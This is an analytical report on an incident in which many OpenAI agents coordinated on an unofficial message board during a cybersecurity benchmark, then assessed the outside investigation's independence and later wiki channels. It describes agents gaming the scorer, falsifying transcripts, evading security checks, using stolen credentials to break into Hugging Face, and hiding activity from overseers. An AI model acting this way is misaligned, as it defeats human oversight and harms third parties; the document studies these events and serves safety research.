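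The investigators also asked whether any of the models were "helpful-only", meaning trained not to refuse harmful requests. Sol was not, and they understand that HPIM was not either. HPIM was also not a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it. The answer about HPIM is presumably based on what OpenAI told the investigators.

The prompt told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues summarise the prompt but do not print it, so readers can't see whether it also told agents to stay inside the test environment. At least one agent understood the prompt to set that limit, writing that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra".

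Agents that reached the message board then received requests and assignments from other agents, and may have treated these as instructions too.

### From the message board to the attack

The main board began at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. At first they mostly helped each other look for valid solutions. This was already against the rules, because OpenAI meant them to work alone. Within an hour, one agent had suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed that it worked. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. By 10 July, most of the messages were about fooling the scorer.

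This work led the agents to Hugging Face. On the morning of 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed that Hugging Face hosted records of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The owner had restricted access to the records, so the agent asked on the board for Hugging Face credentials. Another agent found some a day later, and early on 11 July it got private data out of a Hugging Face server. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had taken part in the attack, but the share soon passed 90%.

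That percentage covers the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, although some may have joined only briefly. It is a better guide to how readily agents joined than the overall figure of 700 out of 1,200, because the 1,200 include agents that had already stopped running.

The times for the main events are reliable to within minutes. Wijk and colleagues put the discovery of the credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, the first private data at about 04:40 on 11 July and the first commands on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 that afternoon. OpenAI's report gives 09:41, 04:38 and 16:07. But the investigators took some technical details from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines, so the two sets of times may not be fully independent.

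### A check that did not exist

OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent that could calculate its flag could have passed by submitting it. The agents on the board thought a correct flag would not be enough.

The agents expected the AI judge that the ExploitGym paper (Wang et al.) describes, which also fails an agent for copying a published attack. They thought the judge would look for where the flag first appeared in the transcript and work out how the agent had obtained it. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

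The agents believed they needed to make it look as if they had captured the flag properly, and the poisoned ones believed they also had to hide that they had already seen it. Their three main projects were replacing the target program with an easier one, falsifying or editing their transcripts, and interfering with the scoring. They broke into Hugging Face to find out how the scoring worked.

The evidence that the agents held this belief is very strong, because they discussed it constantly in their messages and reasoning. It is harder to say how much of the attack the belief caused. If the agents had known that OpenAI had left out the judge, many would probably have submitted their calculated flags. That would still have been cheating, but they would have lost their main reason for attacking another company.

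### How the agents worked together

The agents clearly collaborated. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The figure of 700, which comes from Sol's sweep, is less certain than the other two.

The agents left notes for whoever came next, but they also addressed at least 24,778 messages to specific agents, roughly two in five of the messages with meaningful content. They set up personal mailboxes, and 19 of them began signing messages on 13 July so that others could check who had sent them.

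The main coordinator was the agent that had taken over from the board's founder. Wijk and colleagues estimate that its share of all assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators ran the attack. The main coordinator often told a long-running agent to act as a recruiter. The recruiter looked for agents that had nearly used up their task's computing budget and persuaded them to try experiments that might ruin their own chances.

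On 9 July, for example, an agent agreed to try to restart its working environment, announced the test and promised to report back. It never did, and its transcript ends just after the test. After about ten minutes, the other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test.

These experiments were useful because an agent working alone could not get some information. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so no agent could watch the scorer and then use what it learned. But an agent could leave a program running that reported to the board. One such program revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

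It is less clear how selfless the agents were. Many of those that took risks thought they were poisoned and would fail anyway. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed leaving a program behind to report on the scorer removed its own program shortly before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the others. But many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators did not notice any agent trying to use the others' work without contributing.

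The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) compares this to functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. Under this theory, an agent that knows the others are copies of itself and will reason as it does has a reason to cooperate, because its choice is in effect a choice for all of them. OpenAI's explanation is simpler. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool and believes the habit carried over to unapproved channels. The transcripts fit both explanations, but OpenAI's is better supported because the company found agents improvising such channels during training.

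The agents collaborated on a large scale, with mixed success. By 13 July they had not found a general way past the scorer they imagined, and Wijk and colleagues cannot say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. In one example of plainly poor coordination, an agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead.

### Why agents joined the attack

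Analysis agents read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, from about 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July. They could record several motives for each:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
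| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and the top two categories overlap, since an agent might want another agent's records because they contained a solution or because they showed how the scorer had treated it.

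The figures also cover only one hour. Wijk and colleagues report that hundreds of agents switched to the attack around noon, when the aim was to gain deeper access to Hugging Face's systems, but they don't break down that group's motives.

Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and then coordinated much of the attack, reasoned only that old records might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left. The earlier coordinator hoped that Hugging Face might host the ExploitGym targets. It seemed to lose interest when the agents it had assigned to check found no sign of them.

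The agents often knew that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." In checks of between 10 and 30 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. That is too few transcripts to estimate what share of the agents knew it was out of bounds, but the quotations show that some did.

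Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent called the attack malicious and decided to keep away from it. Another had enough access to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, but it kept using stolen credentials.

In a third case, an agent found that it could send email from a system the agents had broken into. It asked the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent appears, from its name, to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and first got data out of the company's servers.

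A sweep of all 1,300 or so transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none that tried. Some of these agents said that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead. The sweep may have missed cases, but even if it missed half of them, fewer than 1% of the agents considered telling a person.

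### Concealment

The agents took steps to hide what they were doing, mostly from automatic systems. Whenever the investigators saw agents reason about tampering with their transcripts, the purpose was to fool the scorer. According to Sol's summary of one sweep, the agents also reasoned very frequently about getting past automatic security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. In the examples Sol picked out, the agents were thinking short-term, trying to get past whatever was blocking their next step.

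Concealment from people was rare, and most of the examples are weak. One example is the harmless-sounding descriptions of malicious changes. In another, an agent chose a stolen account to request access to a dataset because the account looked well established, which made the dataset's owner more likely to approve the request. A third agent considered keeping a method off the board so that other agents would not overuse it and prompt someone to fix the vulnerability.

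OpenAI also found little evidence that agents were trying to thwart human reviewers. This agreement gives the conclusion some support, but both teams relied on AI models that could have missed rare cases.

The difference between deceiving machines and deceiving people offers only limited reassurance. A falsified transcript misleads a person as easily as a program. The agents may also have ignored people because nobody seemed to be watching, in which case their behavior is weak evidence of what they would have done if they had expected someone to step in.

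### Whether the benchmark contributed

Wijk and colleagues conclude that ExploitGym did contribute. An estimated 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents given these tasks search widely for ways to cheat. Because the tasks involve existing software, agents often thought of downloading other versions of it or looking for instructions online. This led them to Artifactory and then to the message board.

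OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 unsolved ones, which strongly supports the first step. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most 213 tasks, including at most 15 of the other 700. So agents with solvable tasks either rarely reached the board or said little about their tasks there.

But the same behaviour had appeared without ExploitGym. OpenAI describes a training task in May in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach. That agent also tried to break through Artifactory to get to the internet. A few days later, an agent missing a scientific file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. In both cases, as in the July attack, the agent could not complete its task as intended. OpenAI admits that it is difficult to ensure every task is solvable at the scale of its training.

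The way OpenAI ran the test also mattered. There were so many agents, some of which could run for days, that others were always available to continue what one had started.

### What OpenAI's report adds and where it differs

OpenAI's report describes the damage in more detail than the outside report. It says that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. It also covers training, which the investigators could not examine. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during the training runs behind HPIM, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward.

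The outside investigation added most of what the public knows about the agents' aims and organisation. OpenAI's report describes the message board but gives only a short passage to the agents' attempts to trick the evaluator. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recruited each other for risky experiments, that one agent directed much of the work, and that hardly any agents considered alerting a person. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what was already public, and he was far more alarmed by the outside one.

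The clearest difference is about motive. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal answers. This is partly right, since analysis agents recorded an interest in solutions or records for 89 of the 100 agents, but it leaves out what was probably the main motive. The agents could already calculate their flags, and many were confident that their task had no valid solution to steal. If they believed the ExploitGym paper, they would also have expected the judge to reject a copied attack.

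If agents aim only to get the answers, a developer can respond by blocking access to them. But agents that aim to understand and defeat the scorer threaten the developer's means of finding out what they did.

Cotra told Axios that the agents were like students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can replace it. The comparison is good, except that the agents had no equivalent of the footage to replace.

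OpenAI also calls the incident an "outlier scenario", produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. That exact combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's own report describes impossible tasks in training, a model it had trained to be persistent and agents that had been leaving each other messages since May. So something similar could well happen again.

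### Two readings of the incident

Cotra takes the most alarming view, writing in a personal post and not on behalf of METR or her fellow investigators. Six months earlier, researchers knew of cheating such as a single agent editing a test to make it pass. She writes that the attack feels more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover.

She thinks that after another jump of this size, agents might try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that the most advanced ones will probably be capable of this within six months. The hidden agents could then draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them, while the company handed over more of its work. She also fears that this may be the last clear warning, because later agents could be better at hiding what they do. She told Axios that relying on more secure test environments alone was a "losing battle", since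 agents with the same motives would keep getting better at finding holes.

The investigation supports part of this, because the scale, the division of labour and the effort to defeat oversight went well beyond earlier public cases. The findings give less support to the later steps, which depend on what agents would want once they had more power. Almost everything these agents did was aimed at a passing score, and the investigators could not test whether the agents would have gone further. "More than halfway" is Cotra's impression rather than a measurement.

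Eryk Salvaggio rejects this way of looking at the incident. In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, his Cybernetic Forests essay on the two reports, he blames OpenAI's decisions to switch off safeguards, give the models impossible tasks and leave them a way to the internet through Artifactory. He also objects to imagining 1,200 independent minds, since the agents were mostly one model run many times. In his view, talk of "rogue AI" obscures the role of the people who built the system and chose how to run it.

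Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. The evidence supports the first meaning but little more.

Salvaggio is right about who was responsible, and one of OpenAI's later experiments supports his point about safeguards. When OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software used in its public products, the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. But he overstates when he writes that OpenAI did not monitor the models, because its monitoring tools raised alerts in June and July, before and after the attack. His explanation is also incomplete. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for a way to cheat, but it doesn't explain why some agents joined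 the attack after recognising it as out of bounds, when at least one other agent on the same board refused.

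## OpenAI's review of the report and the investigators' independence

OpenAI received six drafts of the investigators' report between 1 and 21 August, before it was published. It commented on four of them and removed information it wanted to keep private. Wijk and colleagues describe this process and stand by their findings, but nobody outside METR, Redwood Research and OpenAI can compare the drafts with the published text.

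### Six drafts in three weeks

The investigators began the first draft in OpenAI's offices and finished it elsewhere on 1 August.

| Draft sent | What was new | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | First version, without confident conclusions | Feedback on 2 August and an invitation to return |
| 2 August | Significant edits based on the feedback | No comments recorded before the second visit |
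| 7 August | Findings from the second visit, and a warning that important events might be missing | Feedback and redactions on 12 August, and another invitation |
| 13 August | Edits based on the feedback | Agreement on 14 August to supply most of the data requested |
| 19 August | Findings from the third visit | Feedback and redactions on 20 August |
| 21 August | Changes based on the feedback and redactions | More redactions and "final edits" on 24 August |

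OpenAI's review clearly improved the evidence, because warnings in the drafts of 1 and 7 August about missing data led to the return visits. OpenAI also had a good reason to help, because otherwise the public would have read that the outside investigators had seen less than half of the attack.

It is much harder to tell how the review affected the wording. Wijk and colleagues write that they made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but they give no examples. Some of this feedback was surely useful, because OpenAI knew its own systems better than the investigators did. Changes to emphasis and tone are more worrying, because they affect how serious the incident seems and leave no visible gap in the text. The investigators were adding new evidence at the same time, so even someone with two drafts might not be able to tell why a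 passage had changed. Some scientific journals deal with this by publishing reviewers' comments alongside the authors' replies. METR and Redwood could have asked to do the same, with any secrets blacked out.

The investigators left OpenAI's offices for good on 16 August, so they could no longer check the transcripts when OpenAI sent its last two rounds of comments on 20 and 24 August. In one footnote they write that they had lost track of which agent wrote a quoted passage and had not collected similar passages before leaving. If OpenAI disputed a fact then, they had to rely on their notes, ask OpenAI to check, or weaken the claim. There is no sign that OpenAI took advantage of this, but supervised access to the records until publication would have avoided the problem.

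The investigators did not get to review OpenAI's report in return. OpenAI's post of 26 August introduces their work with the word "separately", which is a bit too strong, since OpenAI had read six drafts of it and used it in writing its own report. With an advance copy of OpenAI's report, the investigators could have questioned OpenAI's statement that agents' attempts to manipulate records had not affected its logs, or clarified how many working credentials the agent found on 10 July. But because they did not see OpenAI's version, they could not adjust their account to match it.

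### What OpenAI removed

From the start, OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood to describe the scope and terms of the investigation at a high level. It could redact any other information that was not already public, which included almost everything in the transcripts, the message board dump and the interviews. Wijk and colleagues do not describe any right for OpenAI to add text or dictate conclusions. But OpenAI could have removed most of the facts behind the conclusions, which would have made the conclusions close to useless.

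OpenAI used this power much less than it could have. Most of the redactions the investigators mark are there to protect OpenAI's intellectual property.

The most visible restriction was on quoting the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts from chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. They chose the 30 they considered most important and paraphrased many of the others. Curly brackets mark the paraphrases, and angle brackets mark passages where the investigators were unsure what the agent had meant.

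Readers can check one of these paraphrases because OpenAI published the original in its own post the same day. An agent was considering whether to look into a software flaw for another agent, although this would not help with its own task. It wrote, "Yet collective may yield generic route if someone frees time." In the paraphrase by Wijk and colleagues, the agent reasons that its help "might free other agents' time" and that those agents could then find a generally useful approach. That reading is sensible, but it is not clear from the original that the help would free anyone's time. The paraphrase also sounds more fluent and considered than the original. The paraphrases therefore probably convey the gist of the agents' reasoning, but are not reliable for fine points about their motives.

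The example also shows that OpenAI did not consider this excerpt secret. OpenAI limited the number of excerpts, presumably because raw reasoning can reveal something about how a company trains its models. But 100 short excerpts would probably not have revealed much more than 30.

The limit was most harmful where a passage's meaning was unclear, because other researchers would most want to read those passages for themselves. In one case, an agent was considering whether falsified entries could make it look as if it had captured its flag properly. The investigators left this excerpt out because they were not sure how to interpret it and thought a paraphrase would seem too precise. In another case, they published a paraphrase but warned that they might have misunderstood the agent's plan.

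OpenAI also removed figures for the length of the transcripts, the scale of the experiments and the agents' computing budgets. The main coordinator had apparently put its budget in its name, so the published name has "big" in place of the figure. OpenAI names very high reasoning effort as one of the main drivers of the incident, but without the figures, other researchers can't tell how large a budget an agent needed before this behaviour became likely. They also can't tell how much an agent gave up when it sacrificed its "very large" remaining budget for the others.

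The redactions about container resets cover how often the resets happened, how agents studied them and how the investigators allowed for them in their time estimates. A published chart shows when the waves of resets came, but the investigators may have rounded its counts in a way they deliberately do not explain, so the counts can't be treated as exact. Wijk and colleagues do not think the information removed from their account of the agents' work on resets was material to understanding the incident. They are probably right, although other redactions about resets make it harder to check how much of the transcripts is missing.

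The investigators give no such reassurance about HPIM. OpenAI removed some context on how it had trained and used the model, and this redaction is the most likely to matter. Training was out of scope, so the redaction did not remove an answer to any of the seven questions, but it may have removed facts that would have helped others work out where HPIM's persistence came from.

Other cuts are easy to accept, such as the names of some online services and of a Hugging Face account that the agents had used or discussed.

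### The redaction summary statement

On the first page of the report, the investigators write that, except where they explicitly note otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

When OpenAI removed something, the investigators tried to agree with it on wording that would tell readers roughly what was missing. If OpenAI had removed something important and they couldn't agree on such wording, the investigators would have had to change the sentence on the first page. METR calls the changed version "qualified", much as an auditor gives a qualified opinion on a company's accounts. The unqualified version therefore means that the investigators did not believe OpenAI had removed anything important without readers being told. No other outsider could have judged this, because only the investigators knew what the drafts had contained.

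The word "additional" limits the assurance to redactions that the investigators do not mention elsewhere, so it does not cover whether the missing context about HPIM was important. The assurance also applies only to what OpenAI removed from the drafts. OpenAI may have held other relevant information that it never gave the investigators, and the investigators may have dropped or softened passages themselves after hearing OpenAI's feedback.

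The test is also whether something was important to "our conclusions", which concern the seven agreed questions. A fact about OpenAI's safeguards could be very important to the public but not to those conclusions.

METR had already used almost the same sentence in its May *Frontier Risk Report*. It explained there that companies had removed "interesting pieces of color supporting our key claims", but that these removals did not lead it to qualify the sentence. A report can therefore carry the unqualified sentence even after losing a fair amount of supporting evidence.

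METR gave a stronger assurance in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, including the parts Anthropic had redacted from the public version (METR, 2025). METR concluded that the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified the redactions on balance, and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. In the OpenAI investigation, Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's reason for removing information, usually intellectual property, but don't judge whether it was a good one. Their statement addresses whether the missing information was important, so it would still hold if OpenAI had removed something unimportant for a poor reason.

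After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, a reader asked about redactions, and METR's Lucas Sato listed three kinds: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer excerpts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR shared with OpenAI. A similar list would have helped in the investigation report, because its notes about redactions are scattered across 91 pages of text, footnotes and captions.

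### Money

OpenAI did not pay METR or Redwood for the investigation, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Perrigo (2026) reports this sum in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, along with the investigators' warning that their reliance on AI could weaken the investigation. The warning is more important than the sum. The credits could not pay anyone's salary, but they paid for an OpenAI model to analyze OpenAI's records, and that model's biases affected what the investigators learned.

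METR could probably have paid the bill, which was a little over 2% of the roughly $17 million it received through the Audacious Project. Paying would have answered the complaint that it had accepted a gift from the company it was investigating. But it would have made little practical difference, because the investigators also needed OpenAI to lift the model's usual filters and limits.

Money is the weakest reason to doubt the investigators' independence. METR and Redwood received no fee that OpenAI could threaten to withdraw. Companies pay the accounting firms that audit them, often for years, and people still call those audits independent.

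### Information

OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the message board dump. At the end of July this was a serious weakness, but by mid-August the investigators could check one against the other. They also had Hugging Face's published timeline as an outside source for some of the main events.

For other facts, the investigators had only OpenAI's word. Wijk and colleagues usually make this clear by writing that OpenAI "stated" or "attested" them. For example, OpenAI attested that it had erased the old message board on 6 July, and stated that it had seen no agent succeed in creating a Hugging Face account. Most of these claims concern background facts, so the account of what the agents did from 8 to 13 July depends little on them.

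The investigators' evidence about the agents' actions was therefore fairly independent, but their evidence about HPIM, which they could not run, was much less so. Some of what they learned about the model was never made public.

### Publication

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is a good comparison because OpenAI was one of the four companies in it and METR had described its terms only three months earlier. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR says the agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report, and calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit certain evaluations for approval.

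| | *Frontier Risk Report* | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Right to approve the whole public report | No | None described |
| Right to remove non-public information | Yes | Yes |
| Drafts the company saw | A private report, then a courtesy draft of the public report a week before the planned publication date | Six drafts |
| Edits after comments on the draft | Minor edits for accuracy, and some added information | Corrections, and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |
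| Redactions marked in the text | Only those METR considered highly relevant | Many, including minor ones |
| Leaving without the public knowing | Possible until a company had approved any disclosure | Hardly possible, because OpenAI had announced the work on the first day |

The companies had much the same formal power over non-public facts in both cases, but in practice it gave OpenAI more control over the Hugging Face report, because almost everything new in that report came from OpenAI's records. Without OpenAI's consent, METR and Redwood could have published little more than the terms of the agreement and a statement that OpenAI had removed the rest. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR could also draw on tests of public models and on published research, so it would have had something to write even if a company had refused to disclose anything.

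OpenAI also had more influence on the text than the companies in METR's earlier project. METR told those companies that the courtesy draft was a notice, not a request for approval. At OpenAI, the investigators had the company's comments while they revised their report over several rounds.

The investigation did better than the earlier project in two respects. Its report has more notes indicating that something is missing. OpenAI had also already announced the investigation, so it would have had to explain withdrawing, while any of the four companies in the earlier project could have left without anyone finding out.

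### Future access

METR and Redwood might want things from OpenAI later, and the pressure this creates is the hardest to measure. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR's work depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They were aware that their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders into future investigations. They say that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

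METR has an interest in staying on good terms with the companies it studies. It also has a more public-spirited reason to be gentle with them. Companies do not have to share this kind of information, and if the first one to do so gets a very harsh report, others may decide not to share theirs. Both motives would likely bias the investigators in OpenAI's favor, whichever was stronger.

They do not say which judgment calls they mean. METR describes its approach in this position more fully in the *Frontier Risk Report*. It writes that it set a relatively high bar for which redactions it would push back on, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Dropping weak and marginal claims is reasonable, but METR describes dropping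 only the unflattering ones. If an author checks criticism more strictly than praise, the report will be too kind even when every sentence in it is true.

METR also had a reason to want OpenAI's cooperation. In May it said it tentatively planned to repeat the *Frontier Risk Report* exercise in late 2026, and OpenAI would be an obvious participant. So when METR was negotiating redactions with OpenAI in August, it was probably going to ask the company soon for access to its most capable internal models.

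One reader commented under METR's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report* that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This is probably true of routine assessments, which most of the public would not miss. It was less true in August, because OpenAI had admitted that its models had attacked another company and had told the public that METR and Redwood were investigating. If the investigators had quit and explained why, OpenAI would have been very embarrassed. METR and Redwood may therefore have had more bargaining power than usual. There is no public record of how hard they bargained.

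The investigators had little reason to exaggerate OpenAI's failings, so their criticisms are probably sound and may be understated. Their praise deserves more caution, including their descriptions of the exercise as an "excellent precedent" and of OpenAI's researchers as "forthcoming and collaborative". It may well be sincere, and OpenAI did give them a lot of data, but they would have had reasons to write something similar even if they had been less satisfied.

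### Whether the report was independent

The investigators put the word "independent" in their title, and OpenAI also called their work an "independent investigation" when it published its own report. In July it had used the more modest phrase "third-party assessment". Some critics think that nobody should use the word "independent" here. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.
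2. No other industry would call a report independent if the company under investigation had this power.
3. OpenAI could also respond to criticism by refusing access, free model use or an invitation the next time something went wrong.
4. The investigators knew this, and it affected some of their decisions.
5. The report was therefore not independent, and OpenAI should not get the good publicity that comes with the word.

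People who make this argument mainly criticize OpenAI for setting strict terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. They can still think highly of the investigators, who did what they could under terms that suited OpenAI.

The first and fourth premises come from the investigators' account. The second is too sweeping. Research contracts between companies and universities often let the company check a paper for confidential information before publication, and people still call many of these studies independent. But these contracts usually protect the researchers' right to publish their results, whereas OpenAI's power covered everything non-public, whether or not it was a trade secret. The comparison with auditors is also less favourable, because a company that pays its auditor still cannot cut passages from the auditor's opinion.

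The third premise is right about what OpenAI could do, although open retaliation would have lost it some of the goodwill it had gained by inviting the investigators. It would have been safer for OpenAI to invite no one after the next incident, because the public might never learn that a critical report in 2026 was the reason.

The investigators disclosed all these limits, explaining the redaction rule, the free credits and their concern about future access within the first few pages. This is a good answer to anyone who accuses them of misleading the public, and it lets careful readers judge for themselves. But the conflict of interest remains, and many more people will have seen the word "independent" in a headline than will have read the footnote about judgment calls.

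Another reply is that the report contains a lot that is awkward for OpenAI, such as the falsified transcript entries and the gaps in its first selection of records. OpenAI could have removed much of this but did not, so it is very hard to believe that it used its redactions to turn the report into an advertisement.

This reply is incomplete, because readers can see which awkward findings survived but not whether any were removed. OpenAI also had less reason to contest findings about the agents' behaviour, because it was already calling the incident a "warning shot" and publishing unflattering facts, such as the warning signs its staff had seen in May. Judgments about its staff, safeguards and training would probably have been more damaging, but the agreement had already ruled those out. The awkward findings are therefore good evidence that OpenAI did not suppress the story of what the agents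 did, but weaker evidence that it would have accepted serious criticism of the company itself.

The last reply is that OpenAI had no obligation to let anyone in, and without an agreement there would have been no outside report. The public would have had only the accounts from Hugging Face and OpenAI. This is a strong reason for METR and Redwood to have accepted the terms, but it doesn't show that the report was independent.

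The critics are right about OpenAI's control over publication, so "outside investigation" would have been a better name. But calling the report OpenAI's would go too far, because OpenAI did not choose the investigators' methods or write their conclusions, and the two reports give different explanations for why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues claim less in their opening paragraph than in their title, writing that they attempted "to form an independent understanding" of what the models had done. That description is fair, as long as readers remember that OpenAI had a say in how much of it they could publish.

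## After publication: evidence outside the scope and calls for compulsory access

On 4 September, nine days after the two August reports came out, Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents had used it as another message board, sharing ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. OpenAI had known about this for weeks without disclosing it.

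### The German wiki

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found the wiki in late August while searching the open web for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. In June they began addressing one another and pooling their answers. When the site's moderator started deleting their pages that month, the agents made backup copies.

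The researchers had to identify the agents without access to OpenAI's systems. About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither is strong evidence, since anyone can choose such a name and many companies use that cloud. But OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

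OpenAI already knew about the German wiki incident when outsiders made it public, but the company has not explained how it found out. The evidence therefore does not establish the claim in The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* that OpenAI's automated monitoring failed to detect any of it. In a letter to OpenAI, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cites the researchers' suggestion that the company knew by June and took steps to cut off the agents' access. If they are right, OpenAI knew about the wiki before the attack on Hugging Face and throughout the outside investigation.

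*OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman, 9 September) described six separate searches that had each found more than ten additional sites. One researcher counted 18 and Von Arx's group counted 23, mostly old wikis, sites for storing text and link shorteners. The researchers think OpenAI had given the agents difficult research questions and let them read the web but not post on it. Some old sites accept edits through unusual commands, which let the agents post anyway.

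Wijk and colleagues concluded that the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the attack, and their evidence for that still holds. But the agents on the wikis were looking up things like cancer rates in Iowa, not trying to break into software. Agents were evidently ready to set up shared channels in other kinds of work too, so changing or replacing the benchmark would not solve the problem.

The wikis also show the limits of the investigators' coverage figures, which apply to only one message board. OpenAI's text search would not have found an agent that posted only on a German wiki.

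OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. This is correct under the agreed terms. But METR had originally wanted to ask whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, and the wiki activity is the kind of evidence it would have found by asking. A longer date range alone would not have been enough, because all seven questions were about Hugging Face. Three people probably could not have investigated a second incident in six days, but they could have asked OpenAI for a list of similar incidents it already knew about. That would have taken almost no time, and readers would have known how much lay outside the report.

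Four people told Reuters that efforts within OpenAI to widen the company's own probe had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation of the incident, but the denial does not address resistance from other colleagues.

### What OpenAI has said since

In its statement of 9 September, OpenAI said that it was looking more widely at what its agents had done and had found nothing else as serious or as large as the Hugging Face attack. This does not rule out many smaller incidents, and OpenAI did not say how many it had found. It also promised a framework for reporting misbehaviour by models in training, testing and public use.

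OpenAI has given some detail about the last day of the compromise of its own research systems, though the account relies on the company's word. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. The July attackers had hoped to find this kind of information at Hugging Face.

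### METR's investigation at Anthropic

On 9 September METR said that Anthropic had agreed to an investigation of incidents involving its own agents, and that the terms of access would be published. The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests in which a misconfiguration had left Claude models connected to the real internet, although they had been told in their instructions that they were offline. Anthropic counts four incidents in its own assessment, and in each the models got into real companies' systems. Each run involved only one agent, so there was no equivalent of the July message board.

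Anthropic's summary of the terms is short, but METR clearly has more time and wider access to records than it had at OpenAI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One attack, seven agreed questions | Four incidents |
| Running the models | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Not mentioned in the summary |
| Transcripts | Almost all from 7 to 13 July | Wide-ranging, including from outside the dates of the incidents |
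| Staff | Interviews with nine researchers | Staff may share confidential information |
| Time | Two days planned, six in the end | Eight weeks, extendable if both sides agree |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Not mentioned in the summary |

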